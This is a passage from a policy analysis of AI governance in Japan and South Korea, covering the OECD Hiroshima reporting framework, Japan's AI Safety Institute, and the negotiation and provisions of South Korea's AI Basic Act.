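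The OECD then publishes the report in full. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the report's links work, but they do not check the substance of the answers. The OECD may delist a company whose conduct contradicts its report, but someone else would have to discover the contradiction.

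By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports. Of the 25 from the first round, nine came from Japanese companies, including NTT, SoftBank, Fujitsu and the AI developer Preferred Networks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both rounds. South Korea isn't in the G7, but its organisations can take part. None of the large Korean technology companies has done so, and the only Korean participants are a preparatory school, which reported twice, and a company called By My Side Labs.

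The reports contain some information about severe risk. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first twenty reports, found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A few were also studying security problems related to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. The companies had less developed contact with campaign groups than with universities and governments. They strongly objected to anyone ranking their reports.

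Bogen and colleagues were less impressed after reading 24 reports, surveying 110 people who work on or study AI, and interviewing some of those who had designed the questionnaire or might use the results. They found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but seldom gave error rates or test scores, and many did not distinguish what they were doing from what they planned to do. Some of the largest model developers, who had the most to disclose, referred readers to documents on their own websites. Telecoms operators and IT firms added AI to their existing risk procedures and engaged little with problems specific to frontier models. This probably describes most of the Japanese reports, since six of the first nine came from such companies.

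The questionnaire has also moved away from the companies for which the G7 wrote the code. The ministers had in mind "the most advanced AI systems", but according to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD counts as advanced any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, a definition that would include a spam filter. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version for smaller firms and companies that only use AI (OECD 2026). The new reporters include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. The public benefits from knowing how a transport operator manages AI, but RATP can report little about biological weapons risks. Mistral AI, the French model developer, had promised in May to complete a report but was not on the list in late November.

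### Why Japan wanted rules that fit together

Japan also extended the process beyond the G7 in May 2024 by setting up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary grouping of countries that support safe, secure and trustworthy AI. By January 2026 the group had 57 countries and one region as members. A separate Partners Community of 27 companies and international organisations helps these governments apply the process and encourages developers to report.

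The diplomacy was meant to make national rules interoperable, so that a company following one country's rules would not have to start again in another. CSIS, in its report on Japan's governance strategy, attributes this goal to Japan's position. Japan lacks the market dominance that lets the United States set standards and the European Union's ability to drive international standard-setting, but it can get the two to agree on a common core and leave the rest alone. As the only Asian member of the G7, it can also reassure countries that suspect the West of writing the rules for everybody.

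The reports offer some evidence that companies treat following the code and complying with foreign law as a single task. Hersey (2025) noted in the trade press article *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* how much the companies emphasised EU legislation as a guide to their own governance. This suits Japan's aim, but it also suggests that EU law influenced them more than the G7's code did.

CSIS then makes the stronger claim that Japan cares more about interoperability than about reducing the risks of AI at home. Its main evidence is that the chapters on risk in Japan's AI strategies begin with the country's international contribution. The order of paragraphs is weak evidence of motive. The abandoned bill of 2024 is better evidence, since the governing party wanted it partly to avoid foreign criticism. The timing of the institute is also better evidence, since Japan announced it the month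 after Britain and the United States created theirs. Japan's Cabinet Office later argued for a bigger institute on the grounds that Japan should lead in making international rules.

There is also evidence against CSIS's ranking of the two aims. MIC and METI wrote detailed advice for Japanese employers that no foreign government had asked for, and the cabinet's July 2026 plan repeatedly expresses concern about attacks on Japanese computer systems. CSIS published its report before that plan, and its ranking fits 2023 to 2025 fairly well but looks doubtful now.

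If CSIS is right about the earlier period, this would help explain why ethics and safety campaigners in Japan did not fight over the code. Officials were writing for other governments, and campaigners in Tokyo who wanted more about discrimination or loss of control would have had to change a text that seven countries and the EU had already negotiated.

### A small institute with many parents

Ten ministries and agencies and five government-affiliated bodies founded the AI Safety Institute in February 2024. By January 2026 the number of ministries and agencies had risen to twelve, according to Japan AISI's overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI) 概要と2024-25成果* (2026). The institute's office is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which METI and the Digital Agency supervise. The institute studies AI safety and develops testing methods for the government, passes information between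 companies, universities and similar bodies abroad, and works with national research institutes. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

The Cabinet Office calls the institute's budget and staff overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts. Its comparison lists 31 staff for Japan, some of whom also hold posts at IPA or the national research institute RIKEN, and ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. Britain's institute had about 200 people or more by September 2025, 90 of them specialists, and started with £100 million, or roughly ¥20 billion. That is about fifty times Japan's figure, but the two sums cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

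METI's plan for strengthening the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (January 2026), was equally blunt. It said that weak staffing and funding had left the institute's work on safety and security inadequate. It noted that the British institute builds its own testing tools and that the Americans were acquiring the ability to analyse high-risk models made by companies.

The institute is due to receive more money. A December 2025 budget table from Japan's Cabinet Office lists ¥24 billion for AI governance, which has to cover the institute's expansion, the Hiroshima Process, technology against disinformation, safety rules for robots, and help for Southeast Asian governments. The same table lists ¥360.5 billion for developing AI, fifteen times as much.

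The cabinet had already promised to double the institute's staff. In its July 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office adds that the institute should hire more technical specialists, build facilities for testing models, assess how good models are at cyber attack and defence, and share information in a crisis. It also calls for a procedure for ministries to use the test results when they revise their rules. At present, the institute can publish a finding, but nobody has to act on it. The Cabinet Office sets no new staffing target. It says Japan wants to host an AI summit soon, so the diplomatic motive remains.

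### How wide "safety" has become

In September 2024 the institute published a guide on what to look for when testing an AI system, and it revised the guide the following March. The guide has six key elements of AI safety:

- human-centric
- safety
- fairness
- privacy protection
- ensuring security
- transparency

Safety is therefore one of six elements of AI safety in the guide. Fairness and privacy have the same standing as protection against attackers, and a developer who follows the guide has to consider all six. These elements are also principles in the MIC and METI business guidelines, which the institute used as a reference. A companion guide explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to test its defences.

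The Japanese phrasing helps to widen the meaning. The G7's English text uses "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", while the institute's Japanese uses *anzen*, *anshin* and a word for "trustworthy". *Anzen* means safety, but *anshin* is closer to peace of mind than to security against attack. A product can be safe and still leave people uneasy, so officials who promise *anshin* are also promising to address that unease. In its overview, the institute describes its job as supporting public and private efforts so that people will use AI more, with safety and peace of mind.

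Officials take this last part seriously. In March 2026 a member of the Cabinet Office's AI policy staff told one of the institute's working groups what the government expected of the institute. *AISIへの期待* ("Expectations of AISI"; 齊藤, 2026), the slides for the talk, opens with Japan's low use of AI. In 2024 only 27% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China. The next slide is about Japan's low investment. This opening makes sense if the purpose of safety work is to make the public comfortable enough to adopt the technology, though an American or British safety researcher might find it odd.

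By 2026 the term "AI safety" covered almost anything to do with AI and the law. The AI Safety Institute's factsheet on AI safety in Japan has entries for the Trademark Act, the rules for flying drones and a guideline on contracts for farm data.

### What the institute has tested and published

In the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, the institute worked mostly on methods. Its annual summary, *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, reports that staff added material to the testing guide on systems that handle images and sound. They also tried the red-teaming guide on a prototype AI system and used the results to write more detailed procedures. They released a testing tool and data sets that anyone can use, and set up a task force with companies to improve the tool. The institute also leads joint testing in a network of similar bodies from ten countries and regions.

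On 29 October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Japan's Cabinet Office lists the main items as sharing information about testing, developing tools to measure models' capabilities and risks, and discussing where the technology is going. The list does not include access to unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a courtesy call on Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi the same day. She thanked him for the help with safety, the government's use of AI and start-ups, and said she hoped for more investment in Japan, such as a development centre.

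Two days later, Japan AISI published its most ambitious study of harm, the *Report on the Specific Influence on AI Safety* (2025). The report examines how AI affects people other than its users, whereas the institute's earlier guides had concentrated on direct effects on users. The contractor, NRI SecureTechnologies, collected about 50 sources, roughly 70% of them news reports. It picked the 20 that scored highest for impact, likelihood and a specific connection to AI, and grouped them into twelve topics. It also interviewed two organisations for each of five topics.

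The topics are over-reliance on AI, biased output, cyber attacks, obscene material, intellectual property, jobs, the flood of generated content, economic inequality, leaks of confidential information, disinformation, diversity and the environment. The section on over-reliance includes the deaths of a Belgian man, who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and of a 14-year-old in Florida, who died in 2024.

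The researchers then marked which of the six elements each topic relates to. Eight of the twelve topics relate to "human-centric" and only four to "safety". Cyber attacks, the topic closest to severe risk, come under safety and security. No topic covers biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control.

The method explains part of this gap. The contractor looked for social effects that were already visible or nearly so, relied mainly on the news, and took its categories from the "social risks" in the business guidelines. That search was unlikely to turn up a runaway model. But the method was itself a choice, and the institute has not produced an equally thorough report on weapons or control.

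### Common ground, or cover for inaction

A wide meaning of "safety" may leave ethics and safety advocates little to argue about. A researcher who studies biased hiring and one who studies AI-assisted hacking can both find their subject in the institute's guide and in the G7's first action, so neither has to displace the other. Outside Japan, some users of the reports also want both subjects covered. Bogen and colleagues, who include staff of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, recommend that companies state whether their controls deal with "both frontier and current/everyday harms". Japan has kept the broader word "safety" in its institute's name, while Britain has replaced it with "security" and the United States with "standards and innovation".

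But a shared list doesn't mean agreement, because the six elements don't specify what a tester should do first. With 31 staff, the institute must leave most things undone, and its wide remit and small budget could easily produce a fight over priorities. The October report is also closer to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call coexistence than to bridging. It connects cyber attacks with safety and bias with fairness, but doesn't consider how a present harm might grow into a severe one.

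A less friendly reading is that the wide meaning of "safety" hides how little Japan does about severe risk. The record to March 2026 mostly supports the claim that Japan does little, probably less than a reader would expect from the name "AI Safety Institute" alone. The institute's evaluation work consisted largely of guides, tools and a trial on a prototype. Its one broad study of harm left out weapons and loss of control, and the company reports from the Hiroshima Process are unverified.

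"Hides" is harder to defend, because METI and the Cabinet Office have themselves published the institute's shortcomings, with British figures for comparison, and campaigners on severe risk can use that material. There is also little sign that work on fairness gained at the expense of work on severe risk. METI complained that the institute was too weak in general, and both subjects have to share a governance budget that is small next to the one for building AI. That small budget explains the thin record on severe risk better than the breadth of the word "safety" does. Japan's position also explains it better, because the companies with the most capable models are mainly American and Chinese, and Japan has to ask them for access.

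The expansion will make the friendlier reading harder to defend. Most of the new work the cabinet has given the institute concerns frontier models, cyber attacks and national security, although its guide still gives fairness and privacy equal standing. Researchers who care about discrimination had little reason to resent safety work when there was hardly any of it, but they may have more if most of the new specialists work on cyber attacks.

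## How South Korea's AI Basic Act was negotiated

South Korea passed the kind of law that Japan considered and dropped. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly approved on 26 December 2024, imposes binding duties on companies, some of them enforced by fines. It covers both hiring software and the most powerful models, so people worried about discrimination and people worried about catastrophe debated the same bill. Any Korean rights groups that regarded AI safety as a distraction had several years to say so.

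### "Allow first, regulate later"

The government promised the law in its National AI Strategy of December 2019. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised officials during the process and thinks the law is badly designed, which may affect how he explains other people's motives.

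The strategy called for a basic law that would set out principles and prevent harmful side effects, and for a plan to remove rules, following the principle "allow first, regulate later". Under this principle, companies may launch a new AI product unless a law forbids it, and the state writes rules once problems appear. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) added voluntary ethics guidelines for all members of society in 2020, with the aim of "human-centred AI". Japan uses nearly the same phrase. *A Tough Balancing Act*, a study of Korean AI governance, finds that pursuing innovation and safety together has produced confusion and some rules that fit together badly.

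In 2020, the National Human Rights Commission told the Assembly that any law promoting AI should include human rights provisions, Park Cheol-eung reported in the newspaper Asia Economy. The commission, a state body that can only make recommendations, was commenting on an industry bill from November 2019 that had already lapsed. In 2022 it issued guidelines that included assessments of AI's effects on human rights and a ban on discrimination (Asia Economy's *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines*).

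MSIT assigned one of its agencies to draft the basic law and convened four successive task forces of lawyers, scholars and other experts between 2020 and 2023. Members of the Assembly introduced eleven bills. On 14 February 2023, a subcommittee approved a consolidated version with an "allow first, regulate later" clause.

Four organisations led the opposition: Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers; the Institute for Digital Rights; the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, now called the Digital Justice Network; and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a general campaign group. In March 2023 they and others held an emergency press conference against a bill "focused solely on promoting the AI industry". *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee et al., 2025), a report by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, says that the subcommittee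 had barely debated the main issues. MSIT sent the groups a written reply in April, which they rebutted. In August the Human Rights Commission asked the Speaker to delete the clause and add human rights impact assessments. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

MSIT gave up the clause, though accounts differ on when. Park puts the removal in the next Assembly. Chang and colleagues say that the ministry had already dropped it before the old one ended, and that officials told companies in closed meetings that they had "minimally incorporated" the critics' views. The coalition's opinion on the new Assembly's bills (Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, 2024) helps reconcile the two accounts. The four groups wrote that their objections had got the clause removed in the old Assembly,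 but that two new bills had brought it back. One bill's sponsor belonged to the ruling party and the other's to the opposition. The final law did not include the clause.

### Nineteen bills in a month of crisis

The new Assembly produced nineteen AI bills. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's summary, *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both. Every member of the ruling People Power Party signed its main bill, which the government supported. The science and technology committee held a public hearing in September and merged the bills on 26 November after only two subcommittee meetings. During this process, "high-risk AI" became "high-impact AI", a term from a Canadian bill that expired in January 2025.

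On 3 December the coalition submitted its own complete bill as a petition, through an opposition member, Kim Nam-geun. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law the same day and soon withdrew it. On 11 December the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, urged the Assembly to pass the ministry's bill quickly for the country's sake. Three days later the Assembly impeached Yoon Suk Yeol. On 17 December the chairman of the judiciary committee acknowledged that the bill might be incomplete, but said it should go ahead "with the passenger doors open" and members could amend it later.

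The Act passed nine days later without a partisan fight. Byoung-il Oh, Jinbonet's president, wrote for APC, an international network of digital rights groups, that only civil society organisations had criticised it. He added that they wanted an AI law soon, but a stronger one.

### What each party wanted

MSIT wanted a law quickly. In May 2024 Yoo's predecessor, Lee Jong-ho, had warned that the chance to pass one would be lost if the Assembly did not act that month. Park thinks some of this hurry was reasonable, since the Korean public and press tend to blame the government after an accident if no law provides a punishment. He also thinks MSIT wanted more authority. AI policy had gone to the ministry's telecommunications regulators, who had already extended their authority from the post to telephone networks, internet providers and online platforms.

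The parliamentary committee that oversees MSIT also handles broadcasting, one of the most bitterly disputed subjects in Korean politics. Eleven of its twenty members had been journalists, and three had a background in science or technology. The members wanted credit for an early AI law and worked closely with the ministry. Park blames their uneven expertise for mistakes such as two overlapping rules on labelling AI-generated content.

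South Korea has large internet companies of its own. Naver had about 63% of the search market in 2025, compared with Google's 30%, and Kakao dominates mobile messaging. These companies liked the Act's support for industry but disliked the duties it imposed. Five days after the vote, their trade association's research institute published a paper called "Promotion Laws That Block Industry" (Asia Economy's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*). Start-ups had a more practical complaint, as 98% of 101 AI start-ups surveyed in December 2025 did not feel ready to comply (Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026).

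American companies worked through BSA, the software group that had welcomed Japan's principles. In 2021 it asked Korean officials for clearer definitions and advised caution about turning ethical principles into law. In 2025 it opposed compulsory outside certification and asked officials to specify which duties fell on developers and which on the businesses that deploy AI. Park says officials considered these views carefully because of the alliance with the United States, the risk of a trade dispute and Korea's need for American technology.

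Most legal scholars joined the debate late. After the vote, their association set up a committee of 65 experts to work on amendments, according to Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. Its members had trouble agreeing. Park preferred separate rules for each field, because a medical device and a hiring program go wrong in different ways. He says computer scientists paid little attention to the burdens the law might impose.

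The coalition wanted a law similar to the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and puts heavy duties on others. In its October 2024 opinion, the coalition asked for a list of banned systems, penalties for companies that neglect their duties, and compulsory impact assessments. It also wanted people subject to an AI decision to have the right to an explanation and a way to complain. The groups called for an independent regulator because they thought MSIT leaned towards industry and had shown little interest in safety or human rights. The Human Rights Commission largely agreed but concentrated on specific clauses.

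### Was it a bargain?

Park argues that MSIT combined promotion and regulation in one law to win votes. He calls this logrolling, which means joining separate measures so that the supporters of each will vote for the whole. Companies would get public help with research, data and data centres. Progressive lawmakers and the activists they listened to would get rules on risky AI. Park says MSIT officials informally implied that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI but could not get it without some regulation. A law covering every industry also gave the ministry authority over a technology that other ministries wanted to regulate.

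The ministry's public account partly matches this. Its announcement of the vote, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024) ("A new prelude to the age of AI"), listed support for industry alongside a "trust foundation" for high-impact and generative AI. According to Park, officials spoke of balancing promotion and regulation until the bill passed and called the law "pro-innovation" afterwards. In January 2026 they said that it focused on promoting industry and followed a principle of "minimum necessary regulation". Lawmakers boasted that 80 to 90% of it was promotion, and neither they nor the officials mentioned wanting more power.

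The activists' account is harder to reconcile with a bargain. They had no votes to trade and did not endorse the result. Chang and colleagues list some gains, including a definition of affected persons, a right to report violations, stronger labelling rules, and the addition of school assessments to the high-impact list. But the Assembly rejected the bans, the independent regulator and the compulsory impact assessments. It allowed fines only when a company ignores a correction order or breaks one of a few specific rules. The National Intelligence Service requested and received an exemption for AI used in defence and national security.

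Oh's stronger claim, that no lawmaker fought to protect citizens from AI's risks, goes too far. The coalition's own comparison of the bills shows that two opposition members, Kwon Chil-seung and Hwang Hee, had proposed protections. Kwon proposed a clause on banned AI, and Hwang proposed a set of rights for users, including a right to object. So some progressive lawmakers did want stricter rules, as Park says, though apparently none wanted them enough to hold up the law.

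Park's account therefore fits 2023 better than 2024. In 2023 the rights groups and the commission helped to stop a bill, and MSIT dropped the clause they disliked most. By late 2024 both main parties wanted a law, and it is not obvious whose votes still depended on the regulatory clauses. The clauses may have been left over from the earlier fight. Most of the opposition's bills contained similar duties by then, and MSIT was in a hurry and had little reason to renegotiate the clauses.

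The claim about authority also has mixed support. MSIT gained the power to investigate companies and order corrections, but activists had asked for enforcement too, so we can't tell from the clause whether they or the ministry were responsible for it. Demands that would have reduced MSIT's power, such as the one for an independent regulator, failed. But once the law passed, MSIT used detailed rules to narrow the law's reach and promised at least a year without fines. A ministry can want authority over AI without wanting to restrict AI companies much, but this is not what people usually mean by an expanding regulator.

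Park's involvement in the debate is a reason for caution about his account. In 2021 he advised MSIT's leaders not to copy the European approach, but they did not take his advice. He later led a group of scholars whose draft amendments became the model for part of the government's AI action plan, and he has a post at the presidential council that issued the plan. MSIT funded his research, which if anything makes his criticism of the ministry more credible. But his account of the ministry's motives rests partly on informal remarks that nobody else can check, and it presents a law he opposed as the product of ambition and pressure.

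Park and the activists agree on one fault in the law. In *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The rights of affected persons"), Chang Yeo-kyung, who runs the Institute for Digital Rights, told 김 in January 2026 that the law's biggest problem was that it exempted the hospitals and companies that use AI on people. Park makes much the same complaint, although he opposed the European-style law she wanted.

The argument continued after the vote. In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, who had sponsored one of the nineteen bills, proposed delaying the regulatory duties by three years. The Human Rights Commission urged the Assembly to be careful, saying they were needed for transparency, safety and reliability (MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law*, 2025). Hwang's proposal did not win the committee's support. In July 2026 the Assembly received a bill that would instead add human rights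 and anti-discrimination standards to the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*.

### What the rights groups said about frontier AI

Article 32 of the Act covers frontier AI. Developers of systems trained with more than a set amount of computation must identify and reduce the systems' risks and be ready to respond to accidents. Park traces the clause to the declarations from the Bletchley summit of 2023 and the Seoul summit of May 2024, and partly to the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed. The clause therefore seems to have come more from diplomacy and foreign examples than from any campaign in Korea.

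*Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit*, by Minbyun's digital information committee and five other groups (2024), welcomed the effort to raise awareness of AI's risks and to protect "the safety and human rights of citizens". Critics in Britain, by contrast, had used the Bletchley meeting to complain about talk of doomsday. The Korean groups were angry that the organisers had not invited groups critical of the government, and they feared that a few rich countries would write the rules for everyone. They also accused MSIT of contradicting itself by warning about deepfakes while refusing to put penalties in its AI bill for fear of stifling industry.

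The October 2024 opinion was more specific. The groups found that only two of the eleven bills then before the Assembly placed special duties on developers of powerful models. They approved of the ruling party's bill's safety duty for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like. But they argued that the duty should cover any general-purpose model that posed a large enough risk to society, because such models would also make predictions and decisions. They cited the European law and President Biden's executive order as precedents, since both required adversarial testing of high-risk models. They also supported creating an AI safety institute and wanted to make a proposed emergency stop function mandatory for high-risk AI.

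In the same passage, the Korean groups asked developers to publish a summary of their training data, so that people could find out whether a company had used their personal information or copyrighted work. The Stochastic Parrots statement had also asked for disclosure, but as part of an attack on people who talked about runaway AI. The Korean groups listed disclosure alongside safety duties and did not treat them as alternatives.

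The Assembly then kept a safety duty for the largest models and left out the disclosure of training data. This is the outcome that the distraction argument predicts. Chang and colleagues protested against the missing disclosure rule, but they blamed the government's bias towards industry and did not criticise the frontier clause. They also cited a warning in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that competition between countries could lead to deregulation, and called Korea a prime example.

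A year later the rights groups asked for a stricter frontier clause. MSIT had proposed to apply it only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and no Korean model had reached that level. The Human Rights Commission wanted the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. Fifteen organisations, including the four in the coalition, two trade unions and a consumers' union, supported the Commission's recommendation in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025). The lower threshold would not have directly benefited job applicants or patients.

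The threshold was the fourth of eight recommendations, and the others dealt with matters such as affected persons, record-keeping, impact assessments and the exemption for national security, so this was not a campaign against catastrophe. The groups also use "safety" broadly. To show that AI's dangers had arrived, the coalition's October opinion described a bank that dismissed 240 call-centre workers and an industrial robot that crushed a man after mistaking him for a box. It did not mention human extinction or a model escaping control. When the coalition protested on 23 January 2026, the day after the Act took effect, it accused the government of turning "a blind eye to citizens' safety and human rights". Citizens' safety here includes protection from faulty machines and unaccountable decisions, most of which a reader in London or San Francisco might well classify as ethics.

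The sharpest criticism of the frontier clause came from people who wanted less regulation. 김 and 오마르 (2025) criticized it in *통합적 접근의 명암* ("The light and shade of an integrated approach"), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. They praised the Act's support for industry but argued that the computation thresholds, labelling rules and high-impact category would add paperwork without making companies much more accountable.

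This helps to explain why Korean activists use the phrase "present harm" against officials and companies who say that AI is still young and that rules can wait, while American critics use it against people who warn about future disasters. The activist Oh, for example, answered that employers already use recruitment software whose fairness nobody can guarantee. *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* (Sangeun Lee, 2025) describes the same division over the detailed rules, with civil society calling the regulation "virtually non-existent" and industry saying that it would damage competitiveness.

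The rights groups could have ignored frontier rules and lost nothing, so their support is better evidence of a weak rivalry than silence would have been. But it is evidence about only one side. Park's list of the main players includes a ministry, lawmakers, Korean and American companies, academics, activists and the Human Rights Commission, but no organisation that campaigns mainly on catastrophic risk. The rights groups never had to compete with such an organisation for a seat at a hearing or a clause in the bill.

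## What the AI Basic Act requires and whom it protects

The AI Basic Act requires companies to tell people when a product runs on AI, label what it generates, and manage the risks of high-impact AI. Developers of the largest systems must also guard against accidents. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the government believed that no service in South Korea was high-impact and that no model in the world met the conditions for the duty to guard against accidents, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). If so, only the rules on notices and labels applied to anyone at first.

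### Promotion, labels and fines

Most of the Act is about promoting AI. It commits the state to supporting research, data infrastructure, training, start-ups and companies that want to expand abroad. It also provides for three bodies: the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, an AI Policy Center and an AI Safety Institute. Lee found that by July 2026 the government had still not dealt with the AI Policy Center.

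The duties apply to "AI business operators". These are companies that develop and provide AI, and companies that build someone else's AI into their own products or services, such as an online shop whose chatbot runs on another company's language model. Foreign companies have the same duties if their systems affect users in South Korea.

Article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and to mark generated output as AI-generated. If sounds, images or video could pass for real, users must be able to recognise clearly that AI made them. MSIT set out the details in a decree and guidelines. A company can give the advance notice in its terms of use, on packaging, on the screen or on a sign in a shop. A logo is enough for content that people view inside the service. Downloadable content needs either a visible mark or a machine-readable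 one accompanied by at least one visible or audible notice. Deepfakes always need a mark that people can perceive.

Park doubts that this will do much about deepfakes. Most come from private individuals, whom the Act doesn't cover, and anyone can crop a visible mark out of a picture. Lee gives the example of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Act would require a watermark on such a picture but would do nothing for the person in it, who would have to rely on a separate law against sexual violence.

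Companies have found even the labelling rules confusing. By September 2026, MSIT's support desk had received 461 online queries about the Act, 212 of them about transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* ("Gaps in interpretation throughout the AI Basic Act") (조, 2026).

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The law firm Cooley lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users about the use of AI, failing to appoint a required representative in South Korea, and disobeying an order from MSIT or refusing an inspection. A company that neglects its duties on high-impact or frontier AI therefore risks no fine until MSIT has ordered it to comply. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million, about two thousand times as much. MSIT can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which probably deters a large company more than the fine does. Japan's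 AI Promotion Act provides for neither fines nor the suspension of services.

MSIT promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would generally neither investigate nor fine. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for American exporters.

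The grace period is due to end in January 2027. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' body, asked the government to extend it because the detailed standards were still not final (Electronic Times, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”*, "Employers' federation: extend the AI Basic Act's grace period"). MSIT is rewriting its guidelines on what counts as high-impact, and it aims to finish in January but may take until the middle of 2027 (서울신문, 2026, *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화*, "No room to slow AI down"). Fines could therefore begin before companies know which of their systems the strictest rules cover. Lee would rather see the government phase in enforcement, with higher penalties, than extend the grace period again.

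### What counts as high-impact

A system is high-impact under the Act if it is likely to significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and is used in one of the listed areas. The areas are energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren.

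Under Articles 33 to 35, an operator must check whether a product is high-impact before offering it, and can ask MSIT to decide. If it is, the operator must have plans for managing risk and protecting users, provide human oversight, and keep records of what it has done. It must also be able to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training, as far as technically feasible. The operator must "endeavor" to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights.

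MSIT then narrowed the category in its guidelines. Hiring software is high-impact only if the hiring is fully automated, and cars are high-impact only if they can drive without a human driver in at least some conditions (level 4 or above). The decree also exempts self-driving cars, nuclear plants, digital medical products and self-navigating ships from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws for their own field. Park reports that MSIT described the high-impact rules as aimed at future risks, since hardly anything except highly automated cars qualifies now.

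This is an odd description of a rule on biased hiring, which campaigners treat as a typical present harm. MSIT can call it a future risk only because most employers still have a person in the process, though that person may have little influence. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this problem at a seminar in November 2026, described by 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* ("How far does high-impact AI extend?"). If software scores applicants and staff consult the scores, someone has to work out how far the scores determined the result, and Kang wants clearer criteria for doing so. Until MSIT provides them, an employer might escape the high-impact category by having a recruiter glance at each recommendation and approve it.

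### A job applicant under two laws

Park uses a hiring example to show whom the Act protects. Company A develops recruitment software, company B resells it unchanged, and employer C uses it to judge applicant D. Suppose the software is fully automated, so it counts as high-impact even under MSIT's narrow guidelines. The table compares the EU's law with the Korean one as MSIT interprets it.

| | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act, on MSIT's reading |
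|---|---|---|
| A, developer | "Provider": must meet the rules for high-risk AI and make human oversight possible | Operator: owes duties to C |
| B, reseller | "Distributor": has lighter duties, such as checking for the EU's conformity mark | Operator: owes most of the same duties to C |
| C, employer | "Deployer": must oversee the system and tell D about it | "User": A and B must protect it |
| D, applicant | "Affected person": A and C must protect D | "Affected person": nobody has an enforceable duty to D |

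D is excluded in two steps. The National Assembly took the first when it wrote the duties of notice and protection for "users", whom it defined as people or organisations that receive an AI product or service. Buying the software makes C a user, but D only applied for a job and so is not one. Rights groups had persuaded lawmakers to define affected persons as well, but lawmakers attached only one duty to the term, the impact assessment.

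MSIT took the second step in its guidelines. The Act's definition of an operator includes companies that provide products or services "by use of" AI, and MSIT emphasized the word "provide". An employer that uses AI for its own business, or offers only the results of using it, does not provide AI to anybody and so is not an operator. Many readers had assumed that the definition covered employers, hospitals and banks. A and B must protect C and give it notice and explanations. C has no duties under the Act, so the Act does not require it to pass these on to D.

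The impact assessment does little to fill the gap. MSIT cannot fine a company for skipping it or order a company to do it. The Act also assigns it to A and B, who never meet D and may not know how C will use the software, whereas the EU assigns this task to deployers. Park says that Korean developers and resellers will have to imagine how customers might use their products and assess those uses. MSIT's guidelines advise operators to consider affected persons and collect their opinions every three or six months, but Eichen notes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the guidelines are interpretive and not legally binding.

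A court could reject MSIT's interpretation for the same reason. Park thinks the words "by use of" fit C much better than they fit A or B. If a judge agreed, C would need a risk plan and human oversight, which would help D indirectly. But C would still owe notice only to "users", and D is not a user because D has received no AI product. D's position would remain weak until the Assembly changed the text.

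The gap is wider if a company builds its own software. Kang gives the example of a lender that builds a system to assess loan applications. The lender could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is neither a developer nor a user of AI under the Act. If this argument held, the lender would have no duty to tell applicants about the system, and applicants who don't know that AI assessed them can hardly challenge the result. Kang said the law should be clear enough to rule this argument out, but did not say that such lenders are exempt.

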